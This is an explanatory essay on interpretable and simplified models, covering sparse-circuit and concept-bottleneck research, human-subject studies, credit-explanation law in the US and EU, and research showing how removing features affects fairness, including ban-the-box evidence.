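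Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. The team has coupled a sparse model to an existing dense one so that a change to a readable part of the sparse model carries over to the dense one, but the results are preliminary. The team explained three circuits in detail, choosing ones that seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

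Small circuits can also misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. He then searched for a circuit that would perform the absurd task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this correctly more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes. So a search that can switch off any part of a model can create a behaviour that the model never had.

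Another of Drori's tests used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", to match Leo. The two people had opposite genders in every sentence used for the search, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model assigned an average probability of 81% to the right word when both people had the same gender, so it must have been matching the first person. But the search often found a circuit that used the second person's gender and was nearly always wrong on these same-gender sentences. Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. He also set masked parts to zero instead of their averages, which gave smaller circuits but perhaps less faithful ones.

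In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights without choosing a task in advance. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a large body of text the predictions changed, and asked a language model to describe those places with a short rule, such as "after a word for speaking". If zeroing the weight raises the model's error from 2.00 to 2.10, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.02, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. They accepted a rule only if restoring the weight where it applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule covered no more than half the text.

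On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models reliably passed. In Drori's sparse model 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in his dense one and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the two sparse models have no short description of this kind. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

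### Deciding through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has its explanation built in. It scores the input on concepts that people have named, such as "yellow belly" and "black crown" for a bird, then predicts the species from those scores alone. If the last step is a weighted sum, that step is as readable as Burrell's spam filter, which weights words instead of concepts.

Until recently such models were small. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs built a language model with 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). No concept list of that size existed, so they extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them, and trained an annotator to label more than a trillion tokens of text. The model's score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts and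 from an unnamed part that covers whatever the concepts miss. An engineer can strengthen or weaken a concept directly.

The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller tests across a thousandfold range of computation, the concepts caused a small, fixed loss of efficiency. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unnamed part. These results are strong evidence against the common assumption that readable models must fall further behind as they grow, though the company measured readability with its own metrics.

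The training also addresses the problem of unnatural inputs, because the model learns to fill in hidden words from text in which a "missing" marker can replace any word.

However, the exact sum doesn't guarantee that a concept's name is right. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied a version that requires fewer resources in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. This version adds a concept layer to a finished image classifier. They replaced the concepts with random weighted sums of the network's internal numbers. On photographs in 100 categories, these meaningless "concepts" gave nearly the same accuracy as the same number of real ones.

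This works because enough random sums preserve all the information in the original numbers. Suppose the network outputs a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, and the two sums are 2a₁ + a₂ = 7 and a₁ − a₂ = 2. Adding the sums gives 3a₁ = 9, so a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1. A classifier trained on the sums can recover the original numbers, whatever names someone has given the sums.

A test on artificial pictures with known concepts shows how much this can hide. Each picture contained an object from one of 36 classes, such as a red striped square. Schmalwasser and colleagues tried several sources of concept labels, including image models that label pictures automatically. They compared the usual trained last step with one that follows the class definitions, so that an object with the concepts "red", "striped" and "square" is classified as a red striped square.

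| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Accuracy, trained last step | Accuracy, by definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP (an image model) | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (an image model) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (an object detector) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

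The trained last step was almost perfect in every row, even where the concepts were nearly useless. In the last row, following the definitions was hardly better than guessing. Even so, 85% of the concept predictions in that row were correct, probably because most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a detector that rarely finds anything is usually right.

Random labelling errors did little damage because they cancel out in training, but consistent errors, such as reporting a boat whenever there is water, do not. The object detector had learned from natural photographs, so simple shapes on a white background were an unusually hard test for it. Guide Labs also trained with concepts from the start instead of adding them afterwards. But its labels come from an automatic annotator too, so readers told that the concept "medical advice" drove an answer have to trust that the annotator used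 the term as they would.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if all the labels are right and the circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly, other circuits may do so equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced its output exactly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

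For example, XOR is the same as

(x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)

and also the same as

(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁)

One neuron can have two meanings. For example, if a neuron adds two binary inputs, x₁ + x₂, its output is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if both 1 and 2 count as "on" and AND if only 2 does, and both interpretations are correct.

A stricter test changes the network's internal values and checks whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one algorithm could pass this test perfectly in the same network, and that one algorithm could pass it in several places.

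Larger models have the same problem. In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) divided the language model Qwen3-1.7B into 476 components and looked for circuits, or sets of these components. A circuit counted as sufficient if the model's output stayed close to normal when every component outside the circuit took its value from a different question. They kept only circuits that would stop being sufficient if any single component were removed, so these circuits closely resemble minimal sufficient subsets.

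| Exam subject | Circuits found | Median size | Components used by at least one | Components used by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| Second | 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| Third | 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

A researcher who stopped after one circuit would have a list of about 50 components, most of which the model can do without.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can account for the same behaviour. Its explanation is that a network adds up contributions from a huge number of possible circuits, so some very different circuits are bound to produce nearly the same total. Small differences between these totals don't change the network's answer as long as the right answer scores clearly higher than the others.

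The results also depend on the masking method. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares setting neurons to zero with giving them values from other inputs, and reports that the two methods give completely conflicting results for the same neurons. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that circuits can also change when a researcher only rewords the examples.

The results also depend on how finely a researcher divides the network. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components vary little between examples of a task, but removing them damages other tasks as much as the task itself. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, but few of the neurons recur across its examples. Learned features in Gemma-2-2B, a newer and larger model than Pythia-70M, behave much like neurons in this respect.

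Some parts are more stable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that one language model matches verbs to subjects in English and Spanish with largely the same circuit, which encodes whether the subject is singular or plural along a single direction. Two circuits with different components may therefore implement the same mechanism, just as two different gene lists can both measure how fast a tumour grows.

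Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that we could require only that an explanation predict or control the model's behaviour. The bracket circuit predicted a new error, and removing 55 features made the occupation classifier much less dependent on gender, whether or not other circuits would have done as well. An auditor has a harder job, because even if a bank presents a sufficient circuit without any gender features, a second circuit may contain them.

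## Do simpler models help the people who use them?

In the survey on simplified loan and fraud models, people could read the rules but often preferred much less accurate ones. So being able to read a model, or liking it, is poor evidence that people will make better decisions with it. To test that, researchers have to give people the model and a task with a right answer.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four such experiments with a total of 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't fit them to the results. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. This isn't classification, but the model is a weighted sum like the spam filter's score, without the threshold. The simpler version was

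predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these numbers and added weights for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some people saw the weights, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all but one apartment. Differences in behaviour therefore came from how the model was presented rather than from the quality of its predictions.

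In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

### Predicting, following and correcting the model

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were much better than the others at guessing its predictions, by about 0.9 standard deviations judging from the test statistics. But people who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than those who saw none. This is good evidence for removing features, because seeing the weights helped people predict the model only when there were few of them.

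Making the model simpler and visible didn't help people use it better. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the people it was helping, so they would have done best to copy it, but they didn't. People with the visible two-feature model stayed no closer to its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature one, though they reported slightly more confidence in their model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Based on a small pilot, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a small benefit but probably not a big one.

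The last two apartments were traps. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, and the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. People who had no model at all estimated its price better than people who had one. The other was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the formula gives

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

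Few buyers would pay $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment, yet people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The table shows how this result held up. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if seeing the weights made no difference.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Were people with visible weights worse at correcting the three-bathroom price? |
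|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No clear difference (p = 0.996) |

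Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, since a one-line warning closed the gap. The warning also helped with a second invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, but there the gap may have shrunk without closing (p = 0.10).

People who couldn't see the weights were worse at guessing the model's prediction. They wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so their guesses were too low. But they were better at correcting the model's prediction, and their mistake may have helped, because they still had their low guess in front of them when they estimated the price.

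Someone who knows the formula can work out the model's prediction of $1,516,000 exactly, but the calculation doesn't show what the apartment is worth. To catch the error, they need to know something about apartments and notice that this one is unusual. A simple model makes the calculation easier, but it doesn't teach them about apartments or help them notice the unusual ones.

Visible weights are more useful for finding a model's mistakes in advance than for judging cases one at a time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their model's weights, saw that it would overvalue bathrooms, and used this to design test cases it would get wrong. An auditor could look for mistakes the same way before a bank starts using a model.

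The experiments tested only one linear model on one task. People with the two-feature version could also see six facts that the model ignored, and some may have distrusted it for that reason. Users of a classifier have to accept its decision or overrule it, whereas people in these experiments could move part of the way towards the model's answer.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Other things besides the number of features make a model hard to use. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote sets of if-then rules that recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on what they already knew. They varied the rules and timed people's answers. The table gives the extra seconds per correct answer.

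| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more newly defined concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. New concepts slowed people the most, especially when the concepts were given names. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a rule spelled out the conditions in full than when it used a name defined on another line. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan. An engineer who merges twenty features into four newly named ones could therefore produce a shorter list that takes longer to use.

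None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. That may be because participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and because about 60% of the 900 recruits were excluded from the analysis, mostly for failing the practice questions. The type of question mattered more. People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer, and made more mistakes, when working out whether a change in one input would affect the answer than when working out the answer itself. Unfortunately, rejected applicants are likely to have the harder kind of question.

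### Choosing between two models

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested whether explanations help people pick the better of two models. They showed 796 people bar charts of the features that most influenced two models' predictions of Airbnb prices. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The test listings were all in New York, so the New York model was the right choice.

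The charts showed between one and 19 features, and Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features made a difference. The source of the chart mattered, but not consistently. Some charts came from linear models, either the lasso or ridge regression, which penalises squared weights instead. Others came from SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features. One group saw random numbers as a placebo.

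| Source of the chart | Correct choices, 19 features in the data | Correct choices, 27 features in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Random charts can't help anyone, but each came with the model's error on one listing. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people reached 60.2% by choosing the model with the smaller error. That choice would have been right for five of the ten listings in the smaller dataset and six of the ten in the larger one, which almost exactly matches the results. SHAP's 69.5% is then about nine percentage points better than having no information from the charts, and on the larger dataset people did worse with charts from either linear model than with random charts.

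All three sets of experiments used lay people working online for small payments. A loan officer who has seen thousands of applications might notice an odd case no matter how the model looks, but these results can't show whether this is true.

### What US lenders have to tell a rejected applicant

A loan applicant whom a model rejects usually can't choose whether to follow it, and sees only what the lender decides or has to tell them. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons for a rejection. America's Credit Unions notes in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* that a lender can't just reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

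The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in its *Comment for 1002.9*:

- The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one.
- There is no fixed number, but more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, and the notice doesn't have to add that it was too short.
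- The lender must name the real factor, such as "age of automobile", even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear.

A list of four features is almost exactly what this rule requires, but it has to be the right list for that applicant. The CFPB describes two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or below all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and an applicant scores 45:

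| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 15 | 30 | 35 |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The first method ranks credit history first (15 points short, against 10 for income), while the second ranks income first (25 points short, against 20 for credit history). The lender can list all the factors when there are only three, but with a model like the 42-feature loan equation, the choice of method could determine which four the applicant hears about.

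Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score. Factors in a neural network or a large ensemble of trees don't have separate scores, so the lender needs something like masking, despite its problems. A surrogate is risky because it might name a feature that the lender's model never used, which would break the rule.

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on how these rules apply to AI, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions that use complex algorithms, and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) covered whether lenders that use AI can rely on a sample list of reasons. The circulars only interpreted the regulation, so lenders must still give the actual reasons for their decisions.

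The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026. The main changes listed in its summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, concern discrimination, not the reasons for a refusal. They took effect on July 21, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Two organisations sued over them in October, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

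It is less certain how strictly regulators will check the reasons. In November the watchdog group Better Markets criticised a federal bank regulator for ignoring the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will go further than the federal rule by requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and to let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). If a model used 400 features, listing four principal reasons won't be enough. A smaller model helps here because an applicant can check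 four facts in a minute but will probably never check 400.

### What European law adds

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as a poor credit risk. But the score Dun & Bradstreet sent her suggested that her credit was very good, and the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that she couldn't work out from this how the company had arrived at her score.

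The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that this means a concise, easily understood explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". A company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step in detail. It also can't use its system's complexity as a reason to refuse.

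A list of features would probably not be enough either. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand both which of their data the system used and how it used them. The CFPB lets American lenders leave out how they used the data. A scorecard is itself the procedure, so it would probably be enough if the company explained the points in plain words.

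For larger models, the Court suggests telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, for example "you would have got the contract if your monthly income had been €300 higher". Unlike the contrastive explanations described earlier, this gives the size of the change. Applicants also don't have to answer the kind of question that people in the alien experiments found hardest. But the company should calculate the figure with the model that made the decision, because a surrogate can be least faithful close to the dividing line.

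The ruling also limits secrecy, which removing features does not. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the applicant gets to see. The Court found that an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases conflicts with EU law.

Applicants have an advantage over the people who estimated apartment prices because they know the facts of their own case. Glenn Rodríguez could spot the error on his COMPAS form but could not show that it mattered. Telling him what his score would have been with the correct answer would have settled that. It would not have shown whether the score was a sensible way to decide on his parole. Similarly, CK could learn what would have got her the contract and still not know whether she was likely to miss a €10 payment.

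## Does removing features make decisions less fair?

Removing features can change who gets a loan or a college place, as well as how easily people can understand the decision. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simplifying a classifier harms disadvantaged groups. One of their examples is a college that stops reading admissions essays. A student from a poorly funded school who writes an excellent essay then gets no credit for it.

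Suppose an applicant's merit is their test result plus their essay result, each 0 or 1. A college has 80 places, and 200 applicants have passed the test. Of these, 100 come from an advantaged group, A, and 60 of them wrote strong essays. The other 100 come from a disadvantaged group, D, and only 20 of them wrote strong essays.

| How the college fills its 80 places | Average merit | Share from D |
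|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and draw lots | 1.4 | 50% |
| Admit D's strong essayists, then draw lots among the rest | 1.5 | 58% |
| Ignore essays and prefer group A | 1.6 | 0% |
| Rank everyone by full merit | 2.0 | 25% |

Without essays, all 200 applicants look the same, and their average merit is 1 + 80/200 = 1.4. If the college first admits the 20 strong essayists from D, 180 applicants remain, of whom 60 have strong essays. The college then fills the other 60 places by lottery, admitting students with an average merit of 1.33, about 27 of them from D. Across all the admitted students, average merit is 1.5 and D's share is 58%, both higher than under the simple rule.

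A college that ignores essays and cares only about merit has a reason to discriminate. Applicants from group A have an average merit of 1.6 and those from group D have an average of 1.2, so the college would fill every place with applicants from group A. If it read the essays, it would gain nothing from knowing an applicant's group.

However, reading everyone's essays and ranking by full merit cuts D's share from 50% to 25%. Some more complex rule does better than the simple one on both measures, but the full model does not.

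### Two theorems about simple rules

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that much of this holds in general. In their model, each applicant has a set of features x and belongs to group A or group D. A simplification sorts applicants into cells and scores everyone in a cell by the cell's average merit. The decision-maker then admits applicants from the highest-scoring cells until the places run out. Efficiency is the average merit of the applicants admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from group D.

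A rule is simple if each cell fixes the values of some features and leaves the others free. Removing features creates cells like this, and so does a short decision tree. The theorems also need some assumptions about merit, f:

- Applicants with the same features have the same merit, whichever group they belong to.
- A's advantage grows with merit. If f(x) > f(x′), then μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D), where μ is the share of the population with those features in that group. Among those who passed the test, the ratio is 60/20 = 3 for strong essays and 40/80 = 0.5 for weak ones.
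- Different sets of applicants never have exactly the same average merit by coincidence. This excludes features with no effect on merit, which an engineer could remove without harm.

(The college example bends the last assumption, because passing only the test is worth exactly as much as writing only a strong essay. Tiny changes to the numbers would fix this.)

Under the improvement theorem, every simple rule that puts people of different merit in the same cell has an alternative that is at least as good on both measures at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate.

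The proof works by finding a few applicants whose move up or down the ranking improves both efficiency and equity. If a cell contains the same feature combinations from both groups, its best applicants include some from D, and moving them up improves both. In other cells, one can move some of A's weakest applicants down. The hardest case is a rule in which every cell that averages people of different merit contains only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that such a rule must rank some applicant from A above an applicant from D with identical features, and that correcting this improves both measures.

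Their other theorem concerns rules that ignore group membership. If such a rule averages over people of different merit, splitting its cells by group makes it more efficient and less equitable. In each of these cells, A has relatively more of the better applicants, so A's average merit is above the cell's and D's is below. Splitting the cell therefore moves A's applicants up the ranking and D's down.

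A tight limit on the number of features can even make group membership more useful than a qualification. Suppose people can do a job if they have at least two of three skills. Each skill is present in 90% of group A and 10% of group D, the skills are independent within each group, and the groups are of equal size. An employer who hires half the applicants may ask each of them only one question. If it hires those who have one particular skill, 91.0% of them can do the job, but if it hires those in group A, 97.2% can. An algorithm that selects the single most useful feature would keep group membership and discard all three skills.

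### What the theorems don't show

The rule that helped D in the college example treats the two groups differently, and this is unavoidable there. If a share s of the admitted students have strong essays and the college ignores group membership, then

average merit = 1 + s

D's share = ¼s + ⅔(1 − s)

because D wrote a quarter of the strong essays and two-thirds of the weak ones. As s rises, merit goes up and D's share goes down. A college that may not consider group membership therefore faces a real trade-off when it chooses among these 200 applicants.

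This matters legally because, under US law, deliberately treating a protected group differently is one form of discrimination, as Liu and Molinari (2024) explain in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. The Supreme Court has also ruled out the use of race in college admissions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that group D could instead be people from a poor area or with less schooling, and that colleges often do take such characteristics into account.

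Their measure of equity also sets no limit on the share of places that can go to one group. With only 20 places, the improved rule would admit nobody from A, and the measure would count this as perfect equity. Someone who thinks fairness means giving equally qualified people the same chance would disagree.

The assumption about disadvantage is also stronger than it may look. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which D has lower average merit than A (0.174 against 0.182), but higher average merit both among people with a certain feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among people without it (0.050 against 0.047). This reversal, an instance of Simpson's paradox, is possible because a smaller share of D has the feature. A decision-maker who knows only that feature and then learns people's groups would favour D, the opposite of the theorem's conclusion.

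Whether the results extend to linear models is also an open question. The spam filter and the medical scorecards add up points instead of giving each cell its true average, so the proofs don't cover them.

Two people with identical features may differ in merit. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, give the example of wealthier students who raise their test scores with better preparation. A poorer student with the same score is then probably more able, so a college that ignores income underrates that student. Knowing students' income could therefore help the poorer student even if the college keeps every other feature.

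### "Ban the box"

In the United States, many employers used to ask job applicants to tick a box if they had a criminal record. "Ban the box" rules remove this question from application forms, usually postponing it until later in hiring. The rules are meant to help people with records, including many Black men, but they also take away a feature that employers would have used.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box rules took effect. They varied whether each man had a distinctively Black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction. Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without one. At companies that had to remove the question, white applicants received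 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more afterwards.

This is strong evidence that employers relied more on race when they lost the other information. But their beliefs were probably less accurate than those in the model, where a decision-maker knows each group's true average. Agan and Starr think employers overestimated the real racial difference in conviction rates.

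The evidence on employment is much less clear than the evidence on callbacks. Doleac and Hansen estimated that the rules reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 5.1%, as EconoFact reports. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) reproduced a similar fall for 2004 to 2014 but found no significant effect over 2004 to 2019. The early fall came mainly from laws that covered only state employees. These appeared to reduce young Black men's employment by about ten percentage points, which is implausibly large for laws that affect so few jobs. Of the seven employment studies Kaestner and Wang counted, including their own, two found benefits, three found no effect and two found harm.

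*Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a US Census Bureau working paper, corrects errors in how Doleac and Hansen coded the laws. The estimated harm remains in the survey they mainly relied on, but a much larger survey shows no significant effect. I trust the larger survey more because it is more likely to detect an effect of that size.

These results are compatible with the experiment. Kaestner and Wang note that the rules are hard to enforce and that many employers are willing to hire people with records. Applicants rejected by one company may also find work at another. The rules can also help people with convictions. In a study by Craigie that Kaestner and Wang describe, the rules raised their chance of having a public-sector job by about four percentage points. Craigie found no evidence that racial stereotyping increased in public employment, according to CCRC's *New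 national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*.

In *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences Part III*, the law professor Noah Zatz objects to blaming ban-the-box rules for harm caused by employers' stereotyping. His point about responsibility is reasonable, but anyone who removes a feature still has to predict what decision-makers will use in its place.

### Why deleting a protected attribute isn't enough

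Even if group membership is removed as well, other features can serve as proxies for it, meaning that they reveal much of the same information.

Suppose the college ignores both essays and group membership but knows where applicants live. Of the 100 applicants from A, 90 live in the south of the city, while 90 of the 100 from D live in the north. Within each group, essay quality has nothing to do with address. The average merit of southern applicants is then

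(90 × 1.6 + 10 × 1.2) / 100 = 1.56

and that of northern applicants is 1.24. A college that wants the highest merit will fill all 80 places from the south, and D's share will be about 10%. Deleting group membership has raised it only from zero. Nobody at the college has to intend this, because a model trained to predict merit will learn to favour southern addresses by itself.

Deleting every proxy may leave very few features. Liang and colleagues cite research that used people's purchases to predict their gender almost perfectly and their race, income bracket and politics fairly well. A model with thousands of features may be able to combine many weak clues like these.

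Removing one unwanted feature can also make a model rely more on others. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) studied a classifier that predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick. They found that removing hair colour made the classifier more sensitive to whether the celebrities were wearing earrings.

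They also show how limited data can make a removal help one group and hurt another. Suppose the true value is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and an extra feature s equals z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training case has z₁ = 1 and the other two at zero, so s = 1 and the true value is 2. Training chooses the smallest weights that fit this case. With s available, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each. Without s, it gives z₁ a weight of 2. Both models are perfect on the training case, but not on new ones:

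| New case (z₁, z₂, z₃) | True value | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

If most members of one group resemble the first row and most members of another resemble the second, removing s hurts the first group and helps the second, even though s adds no information to the other three features.

A regulator may do better by restricting a feature than by banning it. Liang and colleagues study a regulator who controls the inputs and a company that then builds the most accurate algorithm it can. The regulator wants low error rates for both groups and a small gap between them, which is a different measure of fairness from D's share of admissions. If the algorithm is allowed to use group membership, then for any other feature that affects decisions, some partial restriction, such as adding noise or reporting the feature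 in broad ranges, is better for the regulator than a complete ban.

If the algorithm may not use group membership, some regulators can do best by completely banning a feature such as test scores. Banning group membership itself is worse for every such regulator exactly when, using the remaining features, the best algorithm for each group makes fewer errors on that group than on the other.

### Small models are easier to inspect

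Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that a simple model is easier to check for bias. Anyone who read the four conditions of the short fraud tally described earlier could see that it could never flag customers of one sex. Someone with the weights of Burrell's spam filter can check that it hardly penalises the word "Nigeria". And if COMPAS were a published scorecard, nobody would need to argue about whether it uses race, although its other inputs could still be proxies for race.

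Inspection only helps if someone inspects the model and can change it. People reviewing a short list of features can also notice a bad feature more easily than a missing one. If a college has stopped collecting essays, studying its new formula won't reveal which strong writers it rejected.

A more serious reply is that nobody has the perfect full model that the theorems assume. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume a table with the true merit for every combination of features. With 20 yes-or-no features and two groups, the table has about 2.1 million rows, so a bank with 100,000 past loans has no data for most of them. If half the borrowers in a row repay, an estimate of that rate from five borrowers will typically be off by 22 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points from 500. A full model fitted to so little data could rank people largely by chance, and a smaller group will often have the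 least data.

But a decision-maker can beat a simple rule without the whole table. They only need to find one set of applicants from D who are reliably better than the average of their cell, as the college did with 20 essays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also recognise that avoiding overfitting is a good reason to simplify, but they argue that simplifying reduces equity and that people should take this loss into account.

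To account for the uncertainty, Liu and Molinari develop statistical tests of whether completely excluding a feature is optimal and whether an existing algorithm has a less discriminatory alternative. The second question comes up in US employment cases. If an employer shows that a hiring method with unequal results serves a business need, the challenger can still win by showing that another method would meet the need with less inequality.

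### Who gets a readable decision?

Some systems use a simple model for part of the population and a complex one for the rest. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example trained on the COMPAS data:

1. If the defendant has no prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
2. If the defendant has more than five and is aged 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
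3. If the defendant has one to three and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest.

Defendants under 24 match none of the first three rules, so the random forest always decides their cases. An older defendant with a clean record can read the reason for the decision in one line.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues compare the share of each group that gets a readable decision. Their coverage disparity is the highest share minus the lowest. If the rules give readable decisions to 70% of one group and 45% of another, the disparity is 0.25. It doesn't measure whether the decisions are correct or favourable.

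They trained thousands of these hybrid models with four methods, on the COMPAS data and two US datasets about income and employment. The share of people who got a readable decision often differed widely by age, sex or race. Some differences were close to 1, meaning that nearly everyone in one group got a readable decision and almost nobody in another did. The differences were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three-quarters of people. With one method, African-American defendants in the COMPAS data generally got readable decisions less often than other defendants.

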